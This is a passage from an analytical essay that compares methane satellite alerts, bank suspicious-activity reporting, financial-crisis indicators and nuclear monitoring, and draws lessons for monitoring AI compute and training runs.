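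*Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (Sherwin, El Abbadi et al., 2024) describes a kind of test that compute monitoring still lacks. The researchers released metered amounts of methane in the Arizona desert as satellites passed overhead, and sometimes released none. Six teams then judged from the satellite data whether there was a leak and how large it was. When gas was flowing, the teams detected it 46 times and missed it 41 times. They reported no leaks in the 34 cases when no gas was flowing, although with so few cases the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. Their size estimates were within 50% of the metered amount 55% of the time.

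The conditions were close to ideal because the ground was bare desert and the teams knew the exact coordinates. Sherwin and colleagues caution that some plumes might have been hard to distinguish from background patterns if the teams had not known where to look.

UNEP's analysts usually don't know where to look, and their software raises far more false alarms. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) tested UNEP's model on 200 complete satellite scenes, each about 75 kilometres across. The model detected 207 plumes, missed 104 and raised 1,501 false alarms, so only 12% of its alerts were real. A simpler method had done much worse, raising more than 79,000 false alarms on the same scenes.

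The alerts UNEP sends are much more reliable because people check them. At least two analysts examine each candidate plume, comparing it with the wind direction, known equipment on the ground and earlier images of the same place. A third has to agree before UNEP notifies anyone. In the model's first 11 months of use, analysts verified 2,851 plumes from 25,024 scenes, and UNEP sent 834 notifications. A compute monitor could work the same way, with software set to allow many false alarms and analysts who reject most of them. Methane analysts have an easier job, though, because they can see the plume themselves, whereas a person may be no better than the classifier at interpreting a power trace.

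Counting false alarms is difficult even for methane. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning on hyperspectral radiance* (2026) describes a different model, which flagged 1,513 possible plumes in about 20,000 images. A follow-up check suggested that 355 were probably genuine. The paper acknowledges that there is no worldwide list of places known to be free of methane, so the other 1,158 are only an upper limit on the number of false alarms, and some may be real leaks that nobody has confirmed. Measuring a compute monitor's false alarms would likewise require working data centres that someone had verified were not training a model.

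To attribute a methane plume to an operator, UNEP's analysts compare the image with photographs of the ground and with databases of who owns which oil and gas facilities. UNEP then notifies the government, naming only a "potential" operator. It also writes directly to the operator if it belongs to the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, a voluntary reporting scheme; otherwise, it asks the government to pass the message on. The partnership's members account for 43% of world oil and gas production, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026).

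Like the satellite-based maps of data centres, this method can trace a site to its operator but not much further. That is usually enough for a leak, because the operator controls the valve, but a data centre's operator may only be the landlord of whoever uses the computers.

The IEA says notifications usually go out one to seven days after the satellite detects the plume. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026), by UNEP's own team, gives a looser target of 15 days. The data become public about 30 days after the alert, which gives the operator time to respond first.

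Most methane alerts go unanswered. UNEP's *Invisible but not unseen* reported a 1% response rate for more than 1,200 notified plumes. The rate reached about 12% in 2025, and the latest worldwide figure, published in June, was 13% (UNEP, 2026). A response means only that somebody investigated and sent information back, not that anyone fixed the leak. Some of the rise may come from a change in counting. The early figure was based on information about individual plumes, while the current one is the share of emission sources that drew a response over 12 months, according to New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026).

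Appointing an official to receive the alerts seems to help a great deal. According to the IEA, countries that have done so respond to alerts about nearly a third of the sources, compared with 2% in the 14 notified countries that have not. Part of the difference must be selection, since a government that appoints someone probably already cares more about methane. But without such an official, an alert emailed to the country's UN representative might never reach the engineer at the well.

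By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed repairs or other lasting reductions at 46 sources in 13 countries. That is about 3% of the more than 1,500 sources it had notified governments of by the spring. Růžička and colleagues report that an operator in Oman repaired a faulty valve and a leaking pipe within 48 hours of the notification. An alert in Algeria led to the repair of a leak that had gone on for decades.

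The alerts that didn't lead to fixes weren't necessarily wrong. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues write that, judging by the feedback so far, most of the plumes came from short, permitted events such as planned maintenance or emergency releases. Operators who had done nothing wrong may have been more likely to reply, so the unanswered alerts could include a larger share of serious leaks. A compute monitor would probably also produce many alerts about harmless activity, because most large training runs are legal.

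UNEP can't compel anyone to act. The IEA recommends that governments give their officials legal authority to demand information and repairs from operators, and suggests a non-binding deadline of 30 days for completing the whole process for the most urgent leaks. About seven in eight alerts get no answer, even though repairs are often cheap and the operator can sell the gas it saves. A developer that wanted to keep a training run secret would have far more to lose by replying than a gas operator does.

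The satellites also provide a check on companies' own figures. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) reports a substantial gap between the emissions that members of the partnership report and those observed in scientific studies. When companies measured whole sites instead of adding up estimates for each piece of equipment, some results matched the estimates and others revealed sources the companies had missed. UNEP notes that members own an unusually large share of offshore equipment, which leaks less, so misreporting does not explain the whole gap. Audits of compute use would probably find the same mixture of honest omissions and real differences.

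### Millions of suspicious-activity reports

Banks watch their customers on the government's behalf, much as cloud providers would under know-your-customer rules. When an American bank detects a transaction of $5,000 or more that it suspects involves crime, it normally has to file a suspicious-activity report within 30 days, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It must not tell the customer about the report. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, received about 4.6 million of them in the 2023 fiscal year.

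Software produces most of the alerts, and bank staff reject nearly all of them. The Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, surveyed 19 American financial institutions in 2018. The institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in the previous year and filed about 640,000 reports. At those that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all the reports, roughly one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. Europol found in 2017 that investigators in the European Union followed up about 10% of reports, a share that had hardly changed since 2006.

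Follow-up inquiries understate how useful the reports are, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The US tax authority's criminal investigators say that in more than 80% of the cases they recommended for prosecution between 2020 and 2022, a bank or other business had filed a report about the main suspect. But they may have found the suspect in some other way, and the report may have been a routine record of a cash payment. The system therefore seems to work better as an archive for investigators than as an early warning. Records of compute use could also help investigators after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, even if nobody had read them beforehand.

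Banks file so many reports partly because they can be fined heavily for failing to report a criminal but face little penalty for reporting an innocent customer. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts argued that higher fines can make the reports less informative, because banks respond by reporting almost everything and the government can't tell which cases they consider serious. He suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. A cloud provider with the same incentives would probably report every large customer. Over-reporting would be less of a problem with compute, at least at first, because a regulator could carefully read a few hundred reports a year.

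Fixed thresholds have changed how people behave, and they can also become outdated. American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000. That figure dates from the early 1970s and would be more than $70,000 if it had kept up with inflation, so the rule now covers many transactions that were once too small to report. Banks file about 20 million of these reports a year.

People who know a reporting threshold can stay below it. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, withdrew cash $50,000 at a time until his banks asked about it. According to his indictment, he then made at least 106 withdrawals of less than $10,000, for a total of $952,000. This practice, called structuring, is itself a crime, and the pattern of small withdrawals was easier to prosecute than the large ones. He pleaded guilty to structuring in 2015.

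Innocent people can also produce the same pattern. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of cases in which the tax authority had seized money for structuring alone, and found that the money came from a legal source in 91% of them. Some small-business owners had simply made cash deposits below the limit. Seferis and Fist's method for detecting divided training runs could also flag innocent customers.

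Nobody knows how much money laundering banks miss, but some known failures were enormous. TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in October 2024. According to the US Justice Department, the bank's automatic monitoring left out 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, for more than six years. The bank kept sending reports to the regulator during that time, so the number of reports gave little indication of how much it was not monitoring.

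### Heat maps before and after 2008

Central banks and financial regulators already use dashboards and heat maps of the kind people have suggested for AI compute. The US Office of Financial Research, for example, has published a heat map of 58 indicators, colour-coded from low to high vulnerability. Most of these displays date from after the 2008 crisis.

The best-known single indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap. Analysts add up what households and companies owe, divide it by the country's annual output and subtract the ratio's long-term trend. If debts are 150% of GDP and the trend is 142%, the gap is 8 percentage points. Under the international Basel III rules, it guides how much extra capital regulators should ask banks to hold:

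extra capital = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8, for gaps between 2 and 10 points

For a gap of 8 points, the suggested extra capital would be about 1.9% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The formula gives zero below 2 points and rises to the full 2.5% at 10, so a small false alarm adds little extra capital. Many regulators use their discretion to depart from the formula.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, derived the thresholds by comparing past crises. They looked for indicators that gave as few false alarms as possible while catching at least two-thirds of crises, and so accepted that up to a third might go undetected.

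*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar signal, rapid growth in both credit and asset prices over three years, on data from 42 countries since 1950. A crisis followed within three years in about 40% of cases, compared with about 7% in normal periods. The signal was better than guessing, but about 60% of its warnings were false if only crises within three years count.

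Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit had grown far above its trend in the United States, Britain and Spain, and some economists at the Bank for International Settlements had been warning about such growth for years. Official bodies mostly issued no warning. In April 2006 the International Monetary Fund wrote that spreading credit risk among more investors had made the financial system more resilient. The IMF's evaluation office later blamed the lack of clear warnings partly on groupthink.

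The indicator also missed some countries. Germany's credit had been growing slowly, yet several of its banks needed rescuing because they had bought American mortgage investments. National borrowing figures could not show this foreign risk. A national map of data centres would also miss chips rented abroad.

Indicators that analysts design after a crisis look good when tested on that crisis. *Mapping Heat in the U.S. Financial System* (Aikman, Kiley and colleagues, 2015) combined 44 indicators and found that they would have shown rising risks in the mid-2000s, at least a year before the credit-to-GDP gap did. But the researchers already knew which kinds of risk had mattered.

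The credit-to-GDP gap was also less reliable in real time than it appears in hindsight. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) calculated the gap for the United States using only the data available at each date. Later revisions were as large as the gap itself, mainly because new data changed the estimate of the trend. A compute monitor that looked for departures from a trend would have even more trouble, because it would have only a few years of data and the trend has already steepened.

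The record since 2008 is mixed. In early 2016 China's credit-to-GDP gap reached 30 points, three times the level that signals danger, but no national banking crisis followed within three years. Chinese property developers began to fail in 2021, so the indicator may have picked up a real problem without predicting its form or date. The Chinese government had also tightened lending. If that helped prevent a crisis, the warning would count as a false alarm even though it was useful. The same problem would arise if a regulator stopped a dangerous training run in time.

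In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank collapsed while the American gap was below zero. The bank had lost money on bonds as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover fully, so customers rushed to withdraw them. Four days before the collapse, the head of the US deposit insurer said publicly that American banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on such investments. No rule tied that figure to any action, and because it was a total for all banks, it did not show which one would fail.

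### Access, cooperation and signals that are hard to hide

The systems differ most in whether the monitor has a legal right to look, whether it depends on the people it is watching, and whether the activity has a physical effect that they can't easily suppress:

| System | Legal access | Cooperation needed | Physical signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Stations in many countries, but no inspections until the treaty enters into force | Little, for detection | Seismic waves, very hard to hide |
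| Nuclear material | Inspections by agreement, broader under the Additional Protocol | A great deal | Radiation and traces of material, at close range |
| Methane | Public satellite data, but no power over operators | None for detection, a great deal for repairs | A plume, visible in good weather |
| Money laundering | Laws that require banks to report | Banks must cooperate, but their customers needn't know | None |
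| Financial crises | Laws that require banks to supply statistics | Honest and prompt figures | None |
| AI compute | Notifications of some models, energy reports and some export records | A great deal for usage, little for the capacity of large sites | Heat and power, which reveal little about the type of work |

Physical signals have made the biggest difference to detection. The CTBTO's network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests without North Korea's help. Iraq hid a uranium programme from inspectors who relied largely on its declarations. Outsiders have no physical signal of money laundering to measure, so governments have to rely on what banks choose to report. The Bitcoin mining map had the same problem when miners concealed their locations, and Cambridge could check the decline in mining only because the network's total computing power was public.

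Analysts can estimate a large data centre's capacity without permission, much as they can detect a methane leak from outside. Monitoring how the chips are used is more like monitoring bank transactions, because the most reliable records belong to companies that have reasons to keep them private. The closest precedent for monitoring usage is probably the IAEA's system, which combines declarations that inspectors can check on site with a separate search for undeclared sites. That system took decades to build, and the search for undeclared sites became a serious part of it only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

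Detection has rarely been enough, however. The IAEA caught North Korea's false declaration in time, and UNEP sends accurate alerts that mostly go unanswered. The difference between countries with and without a named contact suggests an inexpensive step for compute monitoring. Before the first alert arrives, each government could appoint an official to receive alerts and give that person the power to demand an explanation.
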